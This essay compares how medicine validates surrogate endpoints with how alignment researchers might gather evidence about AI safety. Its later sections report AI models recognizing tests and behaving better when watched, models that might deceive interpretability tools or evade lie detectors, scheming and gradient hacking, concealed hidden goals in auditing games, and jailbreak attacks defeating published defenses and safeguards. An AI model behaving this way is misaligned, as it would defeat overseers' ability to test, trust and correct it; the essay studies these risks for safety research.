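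Fleming and DeMets consider path D the most important. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lower cholesterol. On average, these treatments cut cholesterol by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent. But they increased deaths from other causes by 24 percent, so overall deaths rose by 1 percent. A later trial found that simvastatin, a statin, cut cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. Lower cholesterol was therefore a good sign with simvastatin but not with the earlier treatments as a group. Developers can establish that a surrogate is reliable only for a specified kind of treatment.

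### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a trial could safely use a surrogate to judge whether a treatment has any effect. In plain words, they are:

1. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
2. When a treatment changes the surrogate, it also changes the average outcome.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate result, those on different treatments do equally well.

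The third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose tumors shrink in 100 patients on a new drug and 100 on an old one, and 40 patients in each group die within two years. If the death rates also match among patients whose tumors did not shrink, tumor shrinkage seems to capture everything that makes one drug better than the other. If instead 55 of the 100 patients on the new drug die, the new drug is probably doing some harm that the tumor measurements miss.

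Statisticians still use these criteria to think about surrogates but rarely to approve them. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024) considers the criteria important in theory but "of limited usefulness in practice". Researchers also can't check the criteria until they know the final outcomes, and by then they no longer need a surrogate for that trial. A surrogate that captures the whole effect of one drug may still miss a side effect of the next.

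### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

A measure can predict which patients will do well but fail to predict which treatments will help them. Suppose 50 patients have slow-growing tumors and 50 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 40 patients respond to a drug, and 90 percent survive for five years whether or not they respond. In the fast-growing group, 10 patients respond, and 50 percent survive for five years, again regardless of response.

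Of the 50 patients who respond, 41 survive, compared with 29 of the 50 who don't. Response therefore predicts survival, but only because it shows who had a slow-growing tumor to begin with. A new drug could double the response rate among fast-growing tumors without saving anyone.

In breast cancer, a substitute measure may predict how individual patients fare without reliably showing which treatment is better. Some patients who receive drugs before surgery have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation, which is called a complete response. Buyse and colleagues report that these patients later relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others. But when researchers compared treatments across 12 trials, those that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more relapses and deaths. Doctors may add to the problem by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients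 whose cancer did not disappear. If that treatment works, it narrows the difference in survival between the original drugs.

To find out whether a surrogate predicts the effect of treatments, statisticians need many randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on both measures. They then plot the trials as points and check how closely the points follow a line. The usual summary is *R*², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. It ranges from 0, when the surrogate has no predictive value, to 1, when it predicts perfectly.

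| Cancer | Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operable breast cancer | No invasive cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse | 12 | 0.03 |
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer | Time until relapse or death | Survival | 8 | 0.85 |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials | Time until the cancer grows or the patient dies | Survival | 10 | 0.98 |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Same | Survival | 22 | 0.46 |

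Such estimates can be rough when there are few trials. The 0.46 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.68. Estimates can also become outdated. Buyse and colleagues connect the decline in the colorectal cancer estimate to the arrival of better treatments for patients whose cancer has started growing again. These treatments affect how long patients live, so the first drug's success in delaying growth is now a weaker guide to survival.

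This method is the best available check on a surrogate because it tests whether a treatment that improves the surrogate will improve the outcome. But a drug that works in a new way may have side effects that none of the earlier drugs had, so even an *R*² of 0.98 is weaker evidence about that drug than about one that works like those already tested.

### How accelerated approvals turned out

In 1992 the FDA began granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions with an unmet need. A company can sell such a drug if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit.

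*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. Confirmatory trials showed improved survival or quality of life for 20 of them (43 percent). The FDA converted 29 to regular approval, ten were withdrawn, and trials for the other seven were still running.

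Not all of the other 57 percent had failed, since some drugs' trials were unfinished and others had been tested again only on surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that over the longer period from 2013 to 2023, the FDA based only 19 of 48 conversions on longer survival. It converted one drug despite a negative confirmatory trial, a case that AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* also mentions. Confirming one surrogate with another does not show whether either predicts survival.

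Newer studies found a similar pattern. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) looked at 90 approved uses from 2012 to 2020. It found evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30; the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) examined 102 confirmatory trials for drugs approved between 1992 and 2022, and 34 of the trials showed a significant effect on survival. These studies cover many of the same drugs, so they are not independent confirmations.

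Early access can be worth it even if most of the drugs don't help patients. Suppose the FDA approves ten drugs three years early, and 1,000 patients a year take each one. If four drugs add six months of life and six shorten it by one month, patients gain 72,000 months and lose 18,000. If the bad drugs shorten life by four months instead, the gains and losses are equal. Whether the policy is worth it therefore depends on how many drugs are bad, how harmful they are, and how quickly the FDA removes them.

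Some drugs approved on a substitute measure have helped patients a great deal. In 2001 the FDA gave accelerated approval to imatinib because it returned the blood of many patients with chronic myeloid leukemia to normal. In a later trial, 89 percent of newly diagnosed patients were alive after five years, far more than with earlier treatments. Without the drug, many of the first patients would have died before that result was available.

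Liu told RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals, that giving such patients access to drugs is good. He objects to how little companies learn afterward, and sees no reason they can't test drugs already on the market more often on outcomes that matter to patients. Cliff suggests focusing on survival in rapidly fatal cancers and collecting good data on quality of life in slower ones, where later treatments make survival harder to interpret. Both suggestions would preserve early access, and seem to me better than abolishing it.

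### One trial or two

The FDA has recently tightened some of its demands for evidence and relaxed others. A 2022 law let it require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and in January 2025 it proposed rules of thumb for judging whether a trial is under way. In August 2025 it proposed that all randomized cancer trials at least check whether a drug shortens survival. The next month, it announced a more flexible process for drugs for very rare genetic diseases.

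The largest change came in February 2026, when FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would by default require one major trial, plus supporting evidence, instead of two. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) explains that the two-trial standard dates from the early 1960s and was meant to catch fluke results. In the previous five years, about 60 percent of new kinds of drug had already won approval with a single trial, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug center, supports the change and expects it to mainly affect drugs for common diseases.

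A second trial is good at catching flukes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drugs work, and a trial correctly passes 90 percent of those but also passes 2.5 percent of the useless ones. One trial passes 270 good drugs and about 18 useless ones. If every drug has to pass two independent trials, 243 good drugs get through and probably no useless ones. But the second trial also keeps 27 good drugs from patients and delays the rest.

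However, a second trial cannot correct a misleading surrogate. Encainide and flecainide would have passed any number of trials that only counted extra heartbeats. Makary and Prasad, quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, similarly argue that even four trials can mislead if their endpoints are dubious. The FDA should therefore insist on good endpoints, but a second trial may still be needed. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace for *It's Official* (2026) that he had worked on drugs that did very well in their first study and worse in the second.

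The supporting evidence can include animal experiments or data about how the drug works, which are often less reliable than a second trial in patients. Analysts quoted by BioSpace expect the FDA to keep asking for more trials when a drug's effect is measured by a short-term surrogate, but the agency has not said exactly when it will. It announced the policy in a journal article instead of an official policy document, so later leaders may apply it differently. By December 2026, the FDA again had an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

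### Why testing more compounds may not help

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) try to explain why drug research became much less efficient while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds per year. The cost of screening a compound later fell tenfold. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, a hundredfold drop in total.

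In their model, every compound has a laboratory score and a true score, which is how well it would do in people. The correlation between the two is 1 if laboratory scores rank compounds exactly as human trials would, and 0 if the ranking is useless. Developers test many compounds in the laboratory, then run human trials on those with high scores to find out whether their true scores are also high.

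Suppose one compound in 100 would work in people, and both scores follow bell curves. If developers test 1,000 compounds for each candidate they pick, they can pick one with a score that only one compound in 1,000 reaches. The table gives the chance that a compound with exactly that score works in people.

| Compounds tested per candidate | Correlation | Chance that the candidate works |
|---|---|---|
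| 1,000 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 17% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley think most people in the industry would barely notice that change, though everyone would notice a tenfold increase in testing.

The last two rows show how a field can become more productive by its own measures and still get less for its money. Suppose a company moves from a test with a correlation of 0.6 to a much faster one with a correlation of 0.3. It now screens a thousand times as many compounds, but its candidates succeed 17 percent of the time instead of 28. If each candidate costs $100 million to test in people, the cost per successful drug rises from about $360 million to $580 million, even if the extra screening is free.

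Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can make drug developers' decisions worse if it mostly agrees with the first test but is only weakly related to results in people.

They suggest that the average correlation has fallen because researchers no longer need a good laboratory model once it has led to effective treatments for a disease. Researchers then move on to diseases that lack good models, and keep using the bad ones because they have nothing better. Managers may also prefer to count compounds because they can't easily measure how well a test predicts human results.

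This explanation is plausible but unproven. The model shows that a modest fall in correlation could cancel out huge gains in speed, but nobody measured the correlations over those 60 years. Scannell and Bosley admit that such estimates are educated guesses at best. Another explanation is that new drugs have to compete with cheap and effective old ones. Scannell and Bosley's proposed remedy is useful even if their explanation is wrong. Researchers can run drugs that have already succeeded or failed in people through today's laboratory tests and see which tests would have predicted the results.

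### Genetic evidence

Researchers have also used genetic evidence to study what a drug might do. Some people are born with variants that make the drug's target protein more or less active. For example, people with variants that disable the gene *PCSK9* have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Companies later developed drugs that block the PCSK9 protein, and large trials found that these drugs also prevent heart attacks.

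In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against databases of genetic findings. Programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval as those without it. The advantage was largest in phases II and III, where developers find out whether a drug works. Programs were 3.7 times as likely to succeed when the evidence came from a database of mostly rare inherited conditions, for which researchers usually know the gene responsible.

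Genetic variants avoid some of the problems with ordinary surrogates. People inherit them largely by chance and before they become ill, so a variant is less likely than a blood test result to be a consequence of the disease. A variant that alters a protein for life can also reveal harmful effects of that change elsewhere in the body. But it can't reveal side effects from the drug acting on some other protein, as in path D.

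Much of the genetic evidence appeared after developers had already chosen their targets, so the comparison partly relies on hindsight. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked whether earlier evidence predicted later success and found that it did for inherited conditions caused by a single gene.

Even with a 2.6-fold improvement, most drugs still fail. If 10 percent of programs without genetic support succeed, 26 percent of those with it will. A genetic link is also only a starting point for finding a drug. Before 2020, large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Excluding genes also supported by a rare inherited condition, only one was the target of an approved diabetes drug. Companies have been slow to use genetic evidence, partly because programs based on it have taken an average of 13 years to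 get from the discovery to a first trial. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8 percent of programs in human trials, barely more than the 4.2 percent among programs no longer in development.

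## What would alignment research need for these practices to carry over?

Drug developers can check a laboratory test against drugs that have already succeeded or failed in people. Alignment researchers can run similar checks on today's AI models, but not on the more capable future models that worry them most. The practices in the table have different requirements, and alignment research meets some of them.

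| Practice | What it needs | What alignment research has |
|---|---|---|
| Record of failed attacks | A fixed target, a precise claim, motivated attackers, and successes that are easy to recognize | Developers can freeze a model and pay attackers, but their claims about it are usually vague |
| Security proof | A definition of the property people want | Definitions of narrow properties only |
| Service record | Designs that change slowly, and failures that people survive | Plenty of use and many small failures, but designs change within months and the worst failures might not be survivable |
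| Surrogate endpoint | Later outcomes to check it against | Outcomes for models that people can still judge, and none for stronger ones |
| Expert agreement | Judges who form their views independently | Researchers who share methods and assumptions, and AI reviewers with similar training |
| Partial results in mathematics | A precisely stated goal | Precise goals for single theorems, but not for alignment as a whole |

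The record of failed attacks is probably the easiest practice to borrow. Suppose a developer freezes one version of a model, hides a password in its instructions, and offers $100,000 to anyone who can get the model to reveal it. The target stays the same, everybody knows what counts as success, and the money attracts attackers. If thousands of people try for a year and fail, the model is probably good at keeping that password secret. But no such contest could test the claim that the model acts as its users intend, because judges would disagree about which answers refute it. Some successful attacks would also go unnoticed, such as getting the model to give subtly bad advice.

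Nobody can start a security proof without defining the property to be proved. Cryptographers can define a forged signature exactly, as one that passes the public check although the key's owner never signed the message. Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI system that "acts as its users intend" that covers requests the users never imagined. A researcher can prove something about a narrower property, but must then argue, without a proof, that it is the property people wanted.

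It is also hard to say what would count as a partial result. Mathematicians know exactly what the twin prime conjecture states, so they could work out that the methods behind the shrinking bound would stop at 6. If a new training method halves the number of dishonest answers, researchers can't work out how far the method could go, because they have no exact statement of what it would have to achieve.

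There isn't much expert agreement yet. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith points out that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is any good.

### Models change within months

Developers often replace their best models within months, which undermines service records most. Boeing has built 737s since the 1960s, so engineers have had decades to learn how the plane fails. By the time people have learned an AI model's rare failures, its developer has usually released another model.

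AI models gain experience faster than aircraft because many copies run at once. Suppose a model completes a billion tasks in six months without deliberately causing serious harm. By the 3/*t* rule from aviation, we can be 95 percent confident that it deliberately causes such harm in fewer than about three tasks per billion. But perhaps only one task in ten million gives it a real opportunity to do serious harm. It has then had only 100 opportunities, and by the same rule we can't exclude the possibility that it would take 3 percent of them. The next model may have different training and more access to other computers, so somebody has to judge whether the old record still applies, as Boeing had to do with the 737 MAX.

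One partial remedy is to keep each new model only slightly more capable than the last. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of models helps people study the next one before its release. If the steps are small, the current models may be able to do the research that the next ones require.

Smaller steps help only if they reduce the risk of a mistake at each step enough to offset the larger number of steps. If developers take 20 steps and have a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model at each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 33 percent. If they halve the size of each step, they need 40 steps, so the risk per step has to fall below about 1 percent to reduce the total risk.

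Researchers can also run the same large set of automated tests on every new model. This at least keeps the measure constant as models change, as long as developers keep the tests out of the training data.

### Models may recognize a test

A cipher works the same way for a tester as for a thief, but an AI model may behave better when it detects a test. This weakens attack records most, because they are useful only if failed attacks suggest that the system is secure.

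Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of situations of a certain kind, and testers set up 200 such situations as traps. If the model never recognizes a trap, the chance that it behaves well in all 200 is less than one in 10,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence that it misbehaves less often than that. If it recognizes 90 percent of the traps and always behaves well in those, the chance of a clean record rises to 37 percent. If its successor recognizes 99 percent, the chance is 90 percent. The successor would look much safer than the original model even though it behaves no better in real use.

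Testers can unknowingly reveal that they are testing a model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research assistant that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They add that models can pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text that a human reviewer would not think to check for.

The most commonly proposed remedy is to examine more than behavior. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If the suspect were far cleverer than the detective, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Researchers can try to find out what an AI model is trying to do by reading its internal activity or its written reasoning. If they could do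 this reliably, it would matter less whether the model had recognized that it was being tested.

The tools for this also have weaknesses. Carlsmith grants that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate its own internals to mislead researchers. He also warns that if developers keep training a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may only have taught the model to evade the detector. A clean result is informative if they use the detector only to check a finished model.

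### Evidence from weaker models

Cryptanalysts can learn about a full cipher from a weakened one because the full cipher repeats much the same rounds. But a more capable AI model may do things that a weaker one could not do at all, such as carry out a long deception. This problem is worst for surrogate measures, which researchers can validate only on models whose behavior they can judge. A measure that predicts misbehavior in those models could fail on stronger ones, just as cholesterol was a good guide to some treatments but not others.

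Many surrogates could also fail together. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Much safety research can reasonably ignore this while no model can do it. If a new model learned how, every paper that had ruled it out would become unreliable at the same time.

Researchers can test in advance how well their methods extend to harder cases. One approach that Carlsmith describes is to train a model on problems of difficulty level one and see whether it also does well at level two, where people can still check the answers. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do well at level three, where they can't. Another is to keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialties to rediscover them with the model's help. String theorists know the right answers, so they can tell whether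 the other physicists got reliable work out of a model whose output those physicists could not check directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments with tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anyone else.

These experiments are valuable because they supply ground truth. Still, the gap between a physicist and a string theorist may be a poor guide to the gap between people and a system far more capable than any of them. Carlsmith acknowledges that the test with difficulty levels fails if a model deliberately behaves well at the levels people can check.

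He doesn't think it is fatal that researchers can never safely test the exact case they fear, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) with a real opportunity to take over. He points out that before handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. This is a fair point about evidence in general. But much of our confidence in Bob comes from a very large service record for human beings, our long experience of people with knives, and we have no comparable record for superintelligences.

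### How much of the work can experiments check?

Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could safely take over much of alignment research, so he needs to know which parts of it people can evaluate. Research that aims to improve a number is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary science is less clear-cut, but scientists can test ideas against experiments and check the mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks humanity's record there is fairly strong. He calls the rest conceptual research. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy and in much speculation about the future, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker.

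Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because it made predictions that others could test. A forecast about the next 20 years does count, because the outcome will be known too late to help anyone evaluate the forecast.

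Alignment research includes both experimental and conceptual questions. An experiment can show whether a training method makes a model deceive people less often. Whether an untested plan would keep a superintelligence under control is a conceptual question, at least for now. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the experimental work because researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model, and many experiments run at the speed of a computer. He would then use that work to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

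The history in the earlier sections mostly supports this division. Mathematicians agreed within days about a proof that nobody understood, while philosophers still disagree about whether the mind is physical.

However, experimental work also involves many judgments that no experiment checks. Bowkis and colleagues note, for example, that researchers trying to provoke a model into misbehaving have to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. A team can count everything correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, like the doctors who saw that encainide suppressed extra heartbeats and wrongly concluded that it helped patients. Carlsmith accepts part of this point, saying that somebody has to combine the experiments into an argument that the system is safe, and that this is partly a conceptual task. So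 even if most alignment research becomes experimental, a decision to release a powerful model will still rest partly on conceptual reasoning, the kind he trusts least.

### Learning from theoretical computer science

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that the usual methods of science and engineering lose many of their guarantees in alignment, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist, or build one, watch it fail and try again. He thought some of the field's main arguments make more sense if we compare them with theoretical computer science, where people have found ingenious ways to learn about problems they can't solve.

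One of Shimi's examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Shimi compares it to the barrier results about P versus NP. The thesis gives people a reason to reject any argument that AI systems will have good goals simply because they are intelligent, though it doesn't show that their goals will be bad.

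Another example is Bostrom's claim that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for simplified mathematical environments, where seeking power is optimal for most goals under certain symmetry conditions. Shimi compares this with a result about the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, which is fast in practice even though mathematicians can construct problems on which it takes exponential time. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that small random changes make these hard problems easy, which explains why people are unlikely to run into one by accident. Shimi suggests that goals that don't reward seeking power may be similarly rare and easy to miss.

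These comparisons are useful, but they can make the arguments about AI look firmer than they are. The barriers to resolving P versus NP are theorems, whereas the orthogonality thesis is an informal argument that a critic can dispute without making a mathematical error. Turner's results are also theorems, but they count possible goals. Developers don't pick one at random, so the share of goals that reward seeking power isn't the chance that a trained model will seek it. Shimi acknowledges that nobody has shown how people would sample from these goals.

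More broadly, Carlsmith asks how much untestable theory engineers needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors, and he seems to think they needed very little. He suspects that a theory about AI that makes no testable predictions may also be less useful. That objection is stronger now than it would have been in 2021, because researchers can use current models to test some ideas about deception that were once purely theoretical.

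Shimi wanted researchers to use every method they could find, including experiments, and to be explicit about what each one can establish. Theoretical computer science seems to me a good model for showing that a kind of plan cannot work, but a poor one for deciding that a particular system is safe to use.

### Errors that nobody detects

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less hopeful than Carlsmith about the evidence that AI-assisted research would produce. They are concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People can judge some things reliably without clear criteria. For example, they can recognize a picture of a bus even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one. They are much less reliable at deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one.

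In one plan, researchers combine all their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next model is not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own). The assessment can be wrong because some of the research is wrong. Even if every paper states its uncertainty correctly, the assessment can still be wrong if the people combining the papers treat related uncertainties as independent.

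Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain type of flaw 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same cases, all three miss it 20 percent of the time, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

Most real groups would fall in between. Suppose a tenth of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses a ninth of the remaining flaws. Each still misses 20 percent overall, but all three together miss about 10.1 percent. Adding a hundred more reviewers like them would only bring this down to 10 percent.

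Checking pairs of papers for shared mistakes isn't enough, because three papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose somebody tosses two coins. Paper A is wrong if the first coin lands heads, paper B is wrong if the second lands heads, and paper C is wrong if the two coins match. Each paper is wrong half the time, and learning that one is wrong doesn't change the odds that either of the others is. Yet all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers can depend on each other in this way.

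They expect AI-generated research to make all this worse. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training also rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. And AI systems can produce research so quickly that people may feel pressure to skim it.

Several proposed remedies would make shared errors easier to find. Researchers could map which conclusions depend on which assumptions, as some safety engineers already do. They could rely on a few decisive papers instead of hundreds, though they would then have to trust whoever selected them. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another look for them with AI assistance, which would give a rough estimate of how many errors get through.

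Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, gave some reasons to be less worried. At the start, developers only need AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that work is easier to check than superhuman research. Companies also have to solve much the same problem if they want AI systems to do good work in biology or business strategy, so they will spend a lot of money on solving it. But Carlsmith concedes that mistakes may do less harm in those fields. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if a flawed safety argument leads it to release a dangerous model.

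The argument about undetected errors also doesn't show how common such errors would be, or that most of them would make a model look safer than it is. Some could make a safe model look dangerous. There is still reason to expect errors that overstate safety, since developers usually want to release their models and may check reassuring results less carefully.

If people knew how large their shared blind spot was, they could allow for it. In the example with three reviewers, an honest assessor who knew that a tenth of flaws were invisible to everyone would never report a chance of a missed flaw below 10 percent, however many reviewers had approved the work. Planted errors can help estimate that figure, but the estimate will probably be too low, because people can only plant kinds of error they have already thought of.

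## What happened when alignment researchers tried these practices?

Researchers who defend AI models have kept a record of attacks for about a decade, longer than they have tried any of the other practices. The record began with programs that identify images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make such a program mistake one object for another. Other teams published defenses and tests in which the attacks failed, and a few specialists then retested those defenses.

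| Year | Who tested again | Defenses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner | 10 | All failed |
| 2018 | Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | 9 | Six failed completely and one partly |
| 2020 | Florian Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All failed |
| 2025 | Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues | 12 | All failed, most of them against over 90 percent of attacks |

The first three studies mostly covered image programs. The 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, covered defenses meant to stop language models from obeying harmful requests or instructions hidden in documents they read. Most of the defenses' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In an online contest, more than 500 people attacked the models and got past every defense they faced.

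The designers' own tests were too weak because they mostly used attacks written for other systems, while the specialists studied each defense and then designed an attack for it. By 2020 designers knew they should do the same, and all 13 teams had tried, but they still missed attacks that Tramèr's group found. Schneier's point about ciphers applies here too, since the teams could only test against attacks they could think of.

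Only two of these 44 defenses held up, and both worked by training the program on attacked images. The failure rate for all published defenses may be lower, because the specialists may have chosen ones that looked weak. The 2018 study is less open to this objection. It tested nine defenses of one kind that a leading conference had accepted that year, and seven failed at least partly.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also measured how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had succeeded with every system they had tried, but that the time an expert needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That was progress only against people working by hand, because in February 2026 the institute described an automated attack that got past safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The automated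 attack set off many alarms, so a company that watched for repeated alarms might catch it.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it

A record of attacks contains only the flaws that somebody found, and nobody knows how many others remain. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team train a hidden flaw into a model for other teams to look for. Because the first team knows which flaw it planted, it can work out what share of planted flaws the others catch.

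Anthropic reported such a game in March 2025. One team trained a model to give whatever answers automated graders would rate highly, even when those answers were bad, and to conceal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, whereas the others could also examine its training data and internal activity.

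In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who helped run the game, says that building the flawed model took the equivalent of eight to 12 months of one person's full-time work. He guesses that another would take one and a half to three months. He also notes that the model differed from a real product in that its unusual training made it less coherent and some of its training documents more or less stated the secret. A team that found one of these documents immediately understood most of what was going on.

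People can play each game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh every time. A single agent found the planted goal in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The researchers could also vary the agents' tools, and those for searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity seemed to help most.

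### Should auditing have a score?

Marks thinks this last step could give alignment auditing a measure that researchers agree they should improve, which the field lacks. People who design training methods can check whether a model scores higher on standard tasks, while alignment researchers mostly argue about which approaches are promising. Marks thinks this makes the field too dependent on a few senior people who don't agree with each other. He proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of flawed models.

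He says this set did not yet exist. There was only one good test model for open-ended audits, so his team had to use it both to improve the agents and to measure them, which he calls "a massive no-no".

In a reply to the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people. He thinks newcomers are right to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing. He also thinks their job is to understand misbehavior in AI systems better than anyone else. A measure chosen now would reflect today's ideas about the problem. Ngo suggests that if someone had told the young Einstein to improve a standard score for theories of physics, Einstein's thought experiments about riding on light beams would have looked like a waste of time.

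Marks agrees that bad measures do harm but says he is proposing a specific measure, which critics should judge on its merits. He also thinks that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to prove an insight is real, as physicists did with the atomic bomb in 1945.

Fabien Roger, another researcher, thinks most of the value lies in building good flawed models. He thinks an auditing method usually finds a given flaw either almost every time or almost never, so raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent matters little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, worries that the flawed models are too easy to audit. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so testers can often expose them just by trying many conversations. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most.

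Greenblatt's objection seems to me the most serious, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on the measure. Success rates on the same planted flaws are useful for comparing tools, but they can't show whether people have planted the right flaws. Marks himself says it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from planted flaws.

He also suggests testing the agents on models already released, to see whether they find the problems that users later discovered. One candidate is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered people too much. This resembles Scannell and Bosley's idea of running old drugs through today's laboratory tests. But the known problems are only those that somebody noticed, so this test can't show how many problems both the users and the agents missed.

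### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Most developers measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these scores measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one ability score per model. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by ability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse on that benchmark.

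| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
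| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the first three benchmarks behave like additional ability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general ability or to the amount of computing used in training. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

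One of their examples shows how this can happen by accident. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is right 95 percent of the time and always assigns 95 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always assigns 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of about 0.05 and the second 0.24. Across language models, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

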